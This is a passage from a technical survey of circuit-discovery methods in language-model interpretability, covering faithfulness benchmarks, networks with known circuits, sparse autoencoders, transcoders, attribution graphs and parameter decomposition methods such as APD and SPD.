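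CMD is also a weak test of very small circuits. The benchmark measures faithfulness at sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and circuits below 1% make up only a hundredth of that range. In GPT-2 small, a method could fail completely with every circuit of up to about 325 connections and still have a CMD of about 0.01. ACDC's circuit for the Greater-Than task has only 68 connections. The benchmark therefore gives good evidence about which methods rank connections well overall, but much weaker evidence about which one finds the smallest circuit.

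Researchers also disagree about how much a circuit depends on the sample of data. *CircuitKIT* reports that EAP and its variants produce highly stable circuits when the data are resampled. The competition team found that some scores changed sign, and Bayat Makou and colleagues got different circuits from repeated searches on the same kind of input. A search can select mostly the same connections each time but differ in the weaker ones, so stability matters most to a researcher who wants to remove every unnecessary connection.

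### Networks with known circuits

Faithfulness does not show whether a search has found the mechanism that the network uses. To check this, researchers can run the search on a network whose mechanism is already known and compare the circuit it finds with the correct one. Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023) builds such networks by compiling short programs into small transformers. One of these programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", and another reverses a list.

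Edge Pruning perfectly recovered the circuits in both Tracr networks. ACDC did too when Conmy and colleagues replaced removed activations with zeros, but it did poorly when they used values from corrupted inputs. The search algorithm and the network were the same in both cases, so the difference came only from the replacement values. Both networks have only two or three layers, and their hand-written programs may be much tidier than anything training produces.

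InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a collection of networks with known circuits. Following its example, Mueller and colleagues trained a network to perform indirect object identification with a circuit they had chosen in advance. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random connection from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5. The results differ from those for faithfulness on the same task:

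| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP, replacing with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Learned masks | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Random connections | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact replacement | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Exact replacement had the best CMD in GPT-2 small but the worst AUROC for recovering the known circuit. EAP with averages had the second-best AUROC but a much worse CMD than the other versions of EAP. The two measures come from different networks, and only one circuit was known, so this disagreement may not be general. Still, the method that finds the most faithful circuits may not be the best at finding the true one.

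Even the highest AUROC leaves many errors. If 1,000 connections lie outside the circuit, an AUROC of 0.81 means that a connection inside it ranks, on average, below 190 of them. Keeping most of the true circuit would therefore mean keeping many false connections too.

### What a shared connection hides

A search can find the right connections and still leave the computation unclear, because one connection combines the influences of many features. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so a single connection between two of these layers covers about 9.4 million pairs of neurons. Researchers can search among individual neurons, but then they have 36,864 neurons to search rather than 12 MLP layers, and each neuron may still help represent several features.

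Influences within a connection can also cancel. Suppose a connection carries two features, and replacing its value changes the logit difference by −1.5 through the first feature and by +1.4 through the second. The total is −0.1, so the search is likely to discard this connection and keep one with a single influence of 0.3. This is reasonable if the aim is only to reproduce the output on those inputs, but the circuit omits two strong influences and may fail on inputs where only one of the features changes. Cancellation could also explain why some connections help in one sample and harm in another, although nobody in the competition tested this.

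Even a circuit with a small share of a model's connections can be hard to interpret. The CodeLlama circuit has 0.03% of the model's connections, but that is still more than 1,000, each between components that may carry several features. Bhaskar and colleagues examined only a small region of it by hand and said that interpreting the whole circuit remained challenging.

Another sign of sharing is that circuits for different tasks overlap. Hanna and colleagues measured this by dividing the number of nodes that two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. This ratio was about 0.25 or more for every pair of tasks, but the same ratio for connections was often only 0.05 to 0.15. Different tasks therefore use many of the same heads and MLP layers but connect them differently. The overlap alone doesn't show whether a shared head does the same job in both tasks or carries different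 features in each.

A better test is to run one task's circuit on another task. The circuits for naming a word's category and for naming a capital city's country had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. One likely reason is that the category circuit was much larger, so it contained more of the components that other tasks need.

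Circuits for closely related tasks can overlap more. Bhaskar and colleagues found a second CodeLlama circuit for prompts that contained solved examples instead of instructions. It shared 653 connections with the first circuit, whereas random circuits of the same sizes would share fewer than one on average. With only these shared connections, the model answered 72.5% of the questions correctly when given instructions and 68.25% when given examples. The full model scored 82% and 89.25%, so the shared connections explain much, but not all, of the behaviour.

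A small circuit can even combine two unrelated tasks. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits from searches on one task with circuits from an equal mixture of two. In one comparison, with circuits limited to 5% of the model, the faithfulness scores were:

| Examples in the search | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on indirect objects |
|---|---|---|
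| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Indirect objects | 0.15 | 1.06 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The first two circuits are almost useless on each other's task, so the model seems to perform the tasks in different ways. But the mixed search produced one circuit of the same size that does both well. Researchers who did not know their examples contained two tasks could easily mistake it for a single mechanism. A real dataset may contain such a mixture without researchers knowing, for instance if a model solves easy and hard questions differently.

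### Looking for one variable inside a head

Once researchers know which heads matter, they may still need to separate the information inside them. In the indirect object task, four heads in GPT-2 small reduce the score of the repeated name. Wang and colleagues found that these heads carry two signals, the name to suppress and its position in the sentence. Mueller and colleagues first tried to separate the signals by assigning each head to one of them. They then searched for directions inside the heads, which reduced the prediction error from 2.45 to 2.20 for the position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for the name. Whole heads are therefore too coarse a unit even in one of the most studied circuits. This does not prove superposition, since the directions may be perpendicular.

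The second track of the benchmark tests this kind of separation. Researchers write down a simple algorithm that the model might follow, and look for the part of an activation vector that holds one of its variables. In addition, for example, one variable records whether to carry a one. To test a candidate, they run the model on 17 + 25 but replace the relevant part of the vector with its value from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If they have found the right part, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such replacements that have the predicted effect. For Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, some of the results were:

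| Part of the vector replaced | Position of the right answer | A city's continent | The carried one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 46 | 53 | 35 |
| Selected single dimensions | 66 | 68 | 47 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 58 | 64 | 38 |
| Directions trained for the variable | 77 | 75 | 54 |

Replacing the whole vector does badly because it also changes everything else the vector represents. The best method, distributed alignment search, trains a set of directions to have the predicted effect. It does better than single dimensions, which suggests that the variables do not line up with the axes. But researchers must specify the variable in advance, so the method cannot discover an unexpected one. Sparse autoencoders learn their features without being given a variable, but here they do worse than the vector's own dimensions.

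None of the methods did well on the variable for the carried 1. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not use this variable at all, or may represent it in a form that directions cannot capture. In the later competition, a team added non-linear functions to the training of the directions and raised the continent score from 75 to 84. Arad and colleagues caution that a flexible enough method can appear to find almost any variable, including one that the model does not use.

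## Searching among features learned from activations

A search for one variable inside a head works only if the researcher names the variable in advance. Sparse autoencoders learn features without this requirement, so researchers can build circuits from those features instead of from heads or neurons. They hope these circuits will be small and easy to understand.

### What a sparse autoencoder learns

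An autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. From an activation vector x, the encoder computes one activation for each learned feature, and the decoder adds up the features' directions in proportion to those activations:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Each column of the matrix D is the direction of one learned feature. There are usually far more features than dimensions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 32 times as many, or 73,728 features for one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. In the standard version, training adjusts the matrices and the constants b and c to minimise the average of

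‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total activation, with a weight λ that the researcher chooses.

In the earlier example of three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, the penalty favours the feature directions over the axes. When only the second feature is on, the activation vector is (−0.5, 0.87). Describing this vector along the two axes takes two activations, whose absolute values add up to 1.37. A learned feature that points the same way as the second feature describes it with a single activation of 1, so the penalty is lower.

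The penalty also makes activations too small. If the right activation is 1 and λ is 0.2, the loss (1 − z)² + 0.2z is lowest at z = 0.9. Shi and colleagues describe several newer designs that control sparsity differently. TopK autoencoders keep only the k largest activations on each input. BatchTopK autoencoders apply the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more features than others. In a JumpReLU autoencoder, each feature has a threshold, and its activation is zero below the threshold and unchanged above it.

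We cannot infer how many features the network has from the size of the learned set, or dictionary. One dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, but only about 12 million ever became active. Several learned features may also describe the same property.

### Circuits with error terms

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained autoencoders on the small language model Pythia-70M. They covered the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream at every layer. Since no autoencoder reconstructs the activations perfectly, they wrote each vector as

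x = x̂ + ε

where ε is the reconstruction error. Adding the error back leaves the model's output unchanged, so they could treat every learned feature and every error as a node in the model's own computation.

Their search resembles the ones for heads and connections. They took pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and used integrated gradients to estimate each node's effect on the choice between "is" and "are". They kept the nodes whose effects exceeded a threshold, then selected connections in a similar way.

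Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on four kinds of subject–verb agreement, while a search among neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is not quite fair, because an error node counts as one node but contains a whole vector. When they removed the errors in the residual stream, the circuits did much worse. They also left the earliest layers intact when measuring faithfulness, since units there tend to respond to particular words that might not occur in the test sentences. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* claims that circuits of plain neurons can be small too.

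For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", they raised the threshold until the circuit was small enough to label by hand. Some of its features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, some detect the end of the clause about the managers and carry the subject's number to that position, and others promote the matching verb forms. This circuit has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning it reproduced only about a fifth of the model's performance.

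### Replacing the MLP layers

Autoencoders describe only activations, so a circuit built from their features still has to pass through the original MLP layers, where a feature's influence varies with the input. For example, if a neuron computes ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1), turning on f₁ raises the neuron's activation by 1 when f₂ is on but has no effect when f₂ is off.

A transcoder avoids this difficulty by imitating the layer itself. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it reads the layer's input and learns to produce the layer's output. In the example, one learned feature can represent "f₁ and f₂". The non-linear step then takes place inside a learned feature, and the direct connection between features in two different layers is a fixed number, the dot product of one feature's output direction and the other's input direction. (Parameter decomposition, which the next section covers,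 divides up the original weights instead of training an imitation.)

A model may strengthen the same feature in many successive layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer would give a separate unit every time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. If a(k) stands for the activations of the features that read at layer k, the imitation of layer l's output is

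ŷ(l) = Σₖ D(k→l) a(k)

where k runs from the first layer to l. Training minimises the reconstruction error over all layers plus a penalty on active features.

The largest versions had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. On the research model, the reconstruction error was about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token on average. On Haiku, it was 21.7%, with 235 active.

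Substituting the transcoder for every MLP layer produces a replacement model. For the research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test was fairly demanding because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors can also build up from layer to layer.

For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model, add the reconstruction errors back, and hold fixed each head's attention pattern, which determines how much the head takes from each token, and the factors that rescale the model's activations. The replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and its only remaining non-linear steps are the features' thresholds.

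### How an attribution graph works

The attribution graph describes this local model. Its nodes are the active features at each token, the token embeddings, the reconstruction errors and the likely outputs. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the value

A(s→t) = aₛ w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. The strength adds up every route through the residual stream and through attention heads with their patterns fixed.

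Suppose a feature in layer 3 adds (1, 0) to the residual stream in that layer and (0, 0.5) in layer 4 for each unit of activation, and a feature in layer 5 reads the stream along (0.6, 0.4). The strength of their direct connection through the stream is (1, 0.5) · (0.6, 0.4) = 0.8, so when the layer 3 feature has an activation of 2, the edge is 1.6. If the layer 5 feature's other incoming edges add up to −0.4, its total input is 1.2, and it becomes active if its threshold is below 1.2.

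Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the transcoder gives no account of where the errors come from.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute value of each edge and divides it by the sum of the absolute values of all edges entering the same node, so the edges into each node add up to 1. Multiplying these normalized values along a path gives the path's strength, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output.

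Suppose the output receives an edge of 3 from feature F and 1 from an error, and F receives 2 from a token and 2 from another error. Then 75% of the output's input comes from F, and half of F's input comes from the token, so the token's influence on the output is 0.375. The remaining 0.625 comes from errors. The replacement score is the share that traces back to the prompt, here 0.375. The completeness score gives partial credit by averaging the non-error share of each node's input, weighted by the node's influence, which gives 0.64 here.

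By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues show the effect of the threshold on a prompt where the model completes an acronym:

| Threshold | Completeness | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
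| 0.90 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 27 |

Completeness falls steadily, and nothing in the table favors one size over another. The researchers chose their default by hand, as a compromise between keeping important paths and keeping the graph readable. The influence scores also ignore signs, so nodes with little net effect can score high enough to be kept. For example, two edges of +5 and −5 into the same target both count as strong, even though they cancel.

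### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model works out the state first or has memorised the answer.

Researchers grouped features with related meanings by hand. In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". There was also evidence of a shortcut alongside the two-step path.

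They then changed the corresponding activations in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step.

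Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic. If a feature feeds directly into another, suppressing the first must weaken the second, because the experiment uses the same fixed connection as the graph. Effects further along, especially on the output, provide the real test of the graph's predictions. To change the output, the researchers often had to push features to negative multiples of their activations because setting them to zero was not enough. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism.

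Predictions can be only roughly right. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path that computes the last digit from 6 and 9, and another that estimates the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The simplified diagrams also leave out necessary parts that the researchers considered uninteresting, such as features that recognise a mathematical problem. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether the diagrams were sufficient to produce the output. Nobody has shown that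 such a diagram meets any of the exact definitions of a minimal circuit.

### How the dictionary changes the size of a circuit

Counting nodes makes sense only if the dictionary divides the computation in a reasonable way. Larger dictionaries often split a general feature into several narrower ones. Suppose a computation has three steps, a larger dictionary replaces each step's feature with k narrower ones, and all of these are active and connected to every feature in the next step:

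| Features per step | Nodes | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 32 |

The network has not changed, but the circuit has grown from 3 nodes to 12. If only one of the narrower features is active on each prompt, the graph for one prompt still has 3 nodes, while a circuit that covers all prompts needs all 12.

Splitting can also make a circuit seem smaller. A search that keeps only features with an effect of at least 0.1 will keep a feature with an effect of 0.3. But if the dictionary splits that feature into six with effects of 0.05 each, the search will discard all six.

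Ameisen and colleagues found a clear case of splitting in Haiku. They wrote 12 prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew. They group features by hand to work around this, but the number of nodes then depends on the researcher's judgement. They tried several automatic ways of grouping features, and none covered every case they needed.

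Some splitting arises because autoencoders are ordinarily trained to reconstruct every large variation in the activations, whether or not it affects the output. Shi and colleagues describe a direction along which activations varied widely, although replacing its value barely changed the output at most tokens. One autoencoder used 593 features for a cluster around that direction, while another, whose training took account of the model's output and later activations, used two.

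Absorption is a related defect, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" and "snake" as perpendicular directions of length one, and both are active for the word "snake". Two accurate features would each have an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature pointing midway between them can reconstruct the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. This lowers the penalty, so training favours a "starts with S" feature that stays off for "snake".

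A circuit for words that start with S then needs the general feature and one more for each absorbed word. With 20 absorbed words, it needs 21 features instead of one. If the search examples include only five of the absorbed words, the search can find only six of the 21 features, and the circuit will fail on the other 15 words.

Matryoshka autoencoders reduce this problem by training nested sets of features, in which the smaller sets must also reconstruct the activations on their own. When the smallest set is used alone, no later "snake" feature is available to compensate for a general feature that fails to activate. Shi and colleagues report that this design cut one measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 in Gemma-2-2B but lowered explained variance by two percentage points. The test covered only first letters. In models of board games, where many of the relevant properties are known, the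 design had no clear advantage.

Reconstruction errors make circuits look smaller than they are, because one error node can hide any number of features. On one prompt that ended in "telephone", the graph had a replacement score of 0.61, so 39% of the influence started from errors. Ameisen and colleagues also asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and they could not trace the source of the refusal.

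The features can also change when researchers repeat training with a different random seed. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares dictionaries from different seeds with random dictionaries. When computing power was limited, the similarity between dictionaries from different seeds could stay within 1.5% of the level for random directions, even though the reconstruction error seemed to have leveled off. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that an autoencoder can function well without reproducible features.

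This makes it harder to check a circuit by repeating the search. Suppose a circuit has ten features, and each has an independent 80% chance of having a close match in a second dictionary. The chance that all ten have a match is only about 11%. The earlier suggestion to keep the connections that most searches select assumes that every search uses the same units.

### Missing steps and different computations

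The graphs in *Circuit Tracing* take attention patterns as given, so they show what information a head moved but not why. In the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model can predict "Sally" by finding the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph omits this search and shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the new one. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter beside the right option without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct.

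Attention depends on pairs of features, one at the attending token and one at the token it attends to. With about 100 active features at each token, there are about 10,000 feature pairs per head for each pair of tokens. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to explain attention patterns through such pairs and adds the results to attribution graphs. Circuits that include these steps explain more but are larger.

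The default graph also leaves out inactive features. In Haiku, features for known people suppress features that make the model decline to answer. When the model does answer, the suppressed features are off, so a default graph built from that one prompt misses this step. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

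A further danger is that the replacement reaches the right output by a different route. Suppose the original model computes "a and b" in its first layer and combines the result with c in its second:

u = ReLU(a + b − 1)

v = ReLU(u + c − 1)

When a, b and c are each 0 or 1, a cross-layer transcoder could compute v with a single first-layer feature, ReLU(a + b + c − 2), and write the result to the second layer's output. The reconstruction would be perfect, and the graph would connect a, b and c directly to v. In the original model, removing u also removes v, but the graph would predict no change in v.

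The penalty can favour this kind of shortcut. For small activations, the penalty is roughly proportional to a feature's activation times the length of all its output vectors joined into one. One feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers adds about 1.41 to the penalty, while two separate features add 2 in total. Merging them helps when the model only repeats a feature, but it can hide a step that matters. Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, one path passed through seven Copenhagen features, whereas the cross-layer version reduced them to features in the first layer. The graph from separate transcoders also showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other in turn, which the cross-layer graph cannot show.

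To see how often such differences matter, they made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the directions of the resulting changes agreed fairly well, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement), but the differences grew over the following layers. In a separate test with 20 prompts, the graph's estimates of how much features influence each other had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of ablating those features. The graphs are therefore useful for choosing experiments, though longer paths need more checking.

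### Near-random features with good scores

Korznikov and colleagues questioned whether the usual scores show that a dictionary has found the network's features. They first generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were active much more often than others. Three of four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most often active. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%.

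For real language models, where the right features are unknown, they compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted ones. One restricted version started each feature with a random direction and never let it move far, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction. The scores for Gemma-2-2B were close:

| Measure | Fully trained | Kept near random directions |
|---|---|---|
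| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For the second measure, one language model describes a feature from examples that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. In a typical test for the last measure, researchers try to make the model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that people in Paris speak French.

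Features kept "near random" still have substantial room to learn. A cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction lets a feature turn by about 37 degrees, which can give it a similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the start. Two random directions in this layer typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The encoder was also free to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the fact-changing score to around 0.6, although detection with one feature hardly suffered. So the results do not show that trained features are random. They present the results as a criticism of the scores, not of sparse autoencoders in general, and they did not test transcoders.

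Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) had found a similar problem in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* by randomising the language model instead of the dictionary. Autoencoders for models with random weights often scored about as well as those for trained models. A model with random weights has learned nothing about language, so a readable feature may reflect patterns in the text itself.

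Nobody appears to have replied directly to Korznikov and colleagues, but Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) helps to interpret their numbers. Chanin scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds, using the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. For detecting a concept with one feature, two single scores had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the gap of 0.03 in the table. For feature descriptions, the threshold was 0.016, so the trained dictionary's lead of 0.03 may be real, though the two studies scored descriptions slightly differently.

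Chanin also found that two other common scores could get worse as training continued, and recommends that researchers stop using them. The most reliable measure used 113 datasets, compared with five in the older version, but still had trouble distinguishing variants of the same design. Improvements in these scores are therefore weak evidence that a new autoencoder will give better circuits. Comparing a new design with the near-random dictionaries is a stricter test, since a design that clearly beats them has probably learned something that the older designs did not.

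### What learned features are good for

Some applications work without a perfect or unique set of features. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions from data in which gender always predicted the profession. A person then looked at the features in the classifier's circuit and removed those that concerned gender. On balanced data, the accuracies (in per cent) were:

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
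|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After removing features | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After removing features and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |

A gender accuracy near 50% means that the classifier's answers carry almost no information about gender. "Worst group" is the accuracy for the combination of gender and profession on which the classifier does worst. The person needed no examples that separated gender from profession, and did not have to know beforehand that gender was the problem. They only had to recognise and remove most of the unwanted features, even if the dictionary had split them.

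Training an autoencoder on the task of interest may also help. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a task for which earlier circuit research had shown which properties matter. Autoencoders trained on sentences from the task did almost as well as a dictionary built from those properties. Autoencoders trained on general text did worse on every test, though the researchers had spent less effort tuning them.

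Other groups have also taken up attribution graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for making them with publicly available models, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring learned features, describes replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. Training the transcoder takes the most computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that, on one high-end processor, a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features would take about 210 hours for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and one with 5 million features would take about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. Researchers can then use the same transcoder to search for circuits on any number of prompts.

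## Splitting the weights into components

Autoencoders and transcoders are trained only on activations, so a circuit made of their features can compute an output differently from the network itself. Parameter decomposition instead writes the network's weights as a sum of components and identifies the few needed on each input. These components become the units of the circuit.

### Why start from the weights

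A network's weights and its neurons' non-linear functions carry out its computation, and activations are the results. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) therefore look for a network's mechanisms in its weights. A single long vector listing all the weights implements the whole computation, and a vector of zeros implements none of it. A component is another vector of the same length that implements part of the computation. It can combine weights from several neurons, heads or layers, so researchers don't have to assume that a mechanism fits inside just one.

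The approach relies on many of the network's weights being unused on any one input. For example, a weight has no effect when it leads out of a neuron that is off. Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in a few neurons across several layers. Braun and colleagues expect a single direction in weight space to hold this fact. Changing the weights along that direction would alter the network's answer to a question about the sky, but should not affect its answer to a question about arithmetic.

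Components also keep the network's original form, because any selection of them adds up to a set of weights that we can run in the network. A transcoder's layers, by contrast, are usually much wider than the ones they replace, so they may compute things that the original layers couldn't. Explaining a network in terms of its weights also makes it easier to plan how to edit those weights to change what the network does.

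### Four demands on a decomposition

Infinitely many sets of vectors add up to a network's weights, and most of them explain nothing. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) set four demands for the newest method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD):

- The components add up to the network's weights.
- On any input, the network needs as few of them as possible.
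- The output stays the same when we remove the others in any combination, wholly or partly.
- Each component is simple.

The first requirement is stricter than matching the network's output, since different weights can produce the same behaviour. The last requirement rules out the trivial answer of counting the whole network as one component.

The third demand is stricter than what most circuit searches require. Suppose one component adds 1 to the output and another subtracts 1. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a search that removes everything outside the circuit at once could discard both. But removing only one changes the output by 1, so both components count as necessary under the third demand.

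The third demand also excludes decompositions that merely memorise the data. We could invent a separate component for every training input, chosen to produce the right output by itself, and add one leftover component to make the total equal the original weights. Each input would then need only one component, but the components would have nothing to do with how the network works. This decomposition fails because leaving in some of the other components would make the output wrong.

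If a decomposition meets the requirement, we can combine explanations of different inputs. When one set of components is enough for one input and another set is enough for a second, the two sets together are enough for both. Hadad and colleagues' results showed that tests of a circuit are easier to work with when they are monotonic in this way.

A circuit can meet the third demand and still be incomplete, because the needed components may not include backups that the network could use. In the earlier network that needs either A or both B and C, A can be the only needed component, because removing B, C or both doesn't change the output as long as A remains.

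### More components than rows

VPD builds its components from subcomponents, each a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix. A rank-one matrix has the form UVᵀ, where U and V are vectors. Given activations x, it outputs (V · x)U, which depends only on the projection of x onto V and always lies along U.

Standard methods such as singular value decomposition split a matrix into at most as many rank-one pieces as it has rows or columns, whichever is fewer. But a larger number of pieces can also add up to the same matrix, and superposition makes this useful. Consider again the three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The matrix that writes them has the rows

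(1, −0.5, −0.5)

(0, 0.87, −0.87)

Singular value decomposition gives two pieces, which can be the two rows. The second feature then needs both pieces, because it writes −0.5 through one and 0.87 through the other. Splitting the matrix by columns instead gives three pieces, one for each feature, so only one piece is used when a single feature is on.

Allowing extra pieces could also lead a method to report mechanisms that the network doesn't have. Suppose the next matrix copies the plane, and we split it into three pieces, one for each feature direction. Each piece reads and writes along its own direction, so when only the first feature is on, the first piece copies it correctly. But the other two pieces also respond, because their directions overlap with the first. With all three pieces, the copy is 1.5 times the correct size. With only the first two, the copy is (1.25, −0.43) instead of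 (1, 0), so it also points in the wrong direction.

The three pieces therefore don't meet the third demand, but two perpendicular pieces do. The first matrix has a separate mechanism for each feature, and the second has a single mechanism that copies the whole plane.

### The first method

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which Braun and colleagues introduced in January 2025, starts with a chosen number of components, each with as many parameters as the network. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then runs the network with only the components with the largest estimated effects, and adjusts them so that the output matches the original. In practice, it fixes the number of active components for a whole batch of inputs rather than for each input. Two penalties also keep the sum of the components close to the original weights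 and favour components that have low rank and span few layers.

Braun and colleagues sometimes had to make the intermediate activations match too. Otherwise APD could find components that produced the right output by a different computation, even though they came from the network's own weights.

They tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One, from Elhage and colleagues, stores five features in two dimensions. APD found one component per feature. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11% too short. With 40 features in ten dimensions, the directions were almost as accurate and the components were about 6% too short.

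A harder test was the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. APD found a component for each function, though some components also computed part of a second one. To check that the components were separate, Braun and colleagues removed half of them at random. The output changed little when the components for the active inputs were kept, and much more when those components were removed. When the researchers divided the 50 neurons between two layers, APD found components that spanned both layers, but more of them mixed two functions than before.

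APD would be hard to use on a language model. It needs an estimate of how many components are active at once, which researchers wouldn't know in advance, and its results are very sensitive to that number. Its gradient estimates can be wrong, so training may adjust the wrong components. It also needs a lot of memory. For the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues later studied, which has 28 million weights outside its embeddings, 10,000 full-sized components would require storing 280 billion numbers.

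### Learning what the network can do without

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) dealt with all three problems by changing both the units and how training selects them. Its method, SPD, uses rank-one subcomponents, which take far less memory. SPD learns a causal importance for each subcomponent on each input, instead of choosing a fixed number of subcomponents. The causal importance is a number g from 0 to 1 that represents how much of the subcomponent the network needs. A small neural network predicts g from the subcomponent's own activation.

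During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. With g at 0.95, SPD can reduce the subcomponent by at most 5%.

The masked network has to reproduce the original output, while a penalty pushes every importance g towards zero. A subcomponent therefore keeps a high importance only if removing it would change the output. Because the masks are random, training tests many combinations of partial removals. Almost every input can also update all the subcomponents, whereas APD updates only the ones it has selected.

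The two methods gave these results on the toy networks:

| Network | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| Five features in two dimensions | right directions, 11% too short | right directions, less than 1% too short |
| The same network with a copying matrix in the middle | failed | five subcomponents for the features, two for copying |
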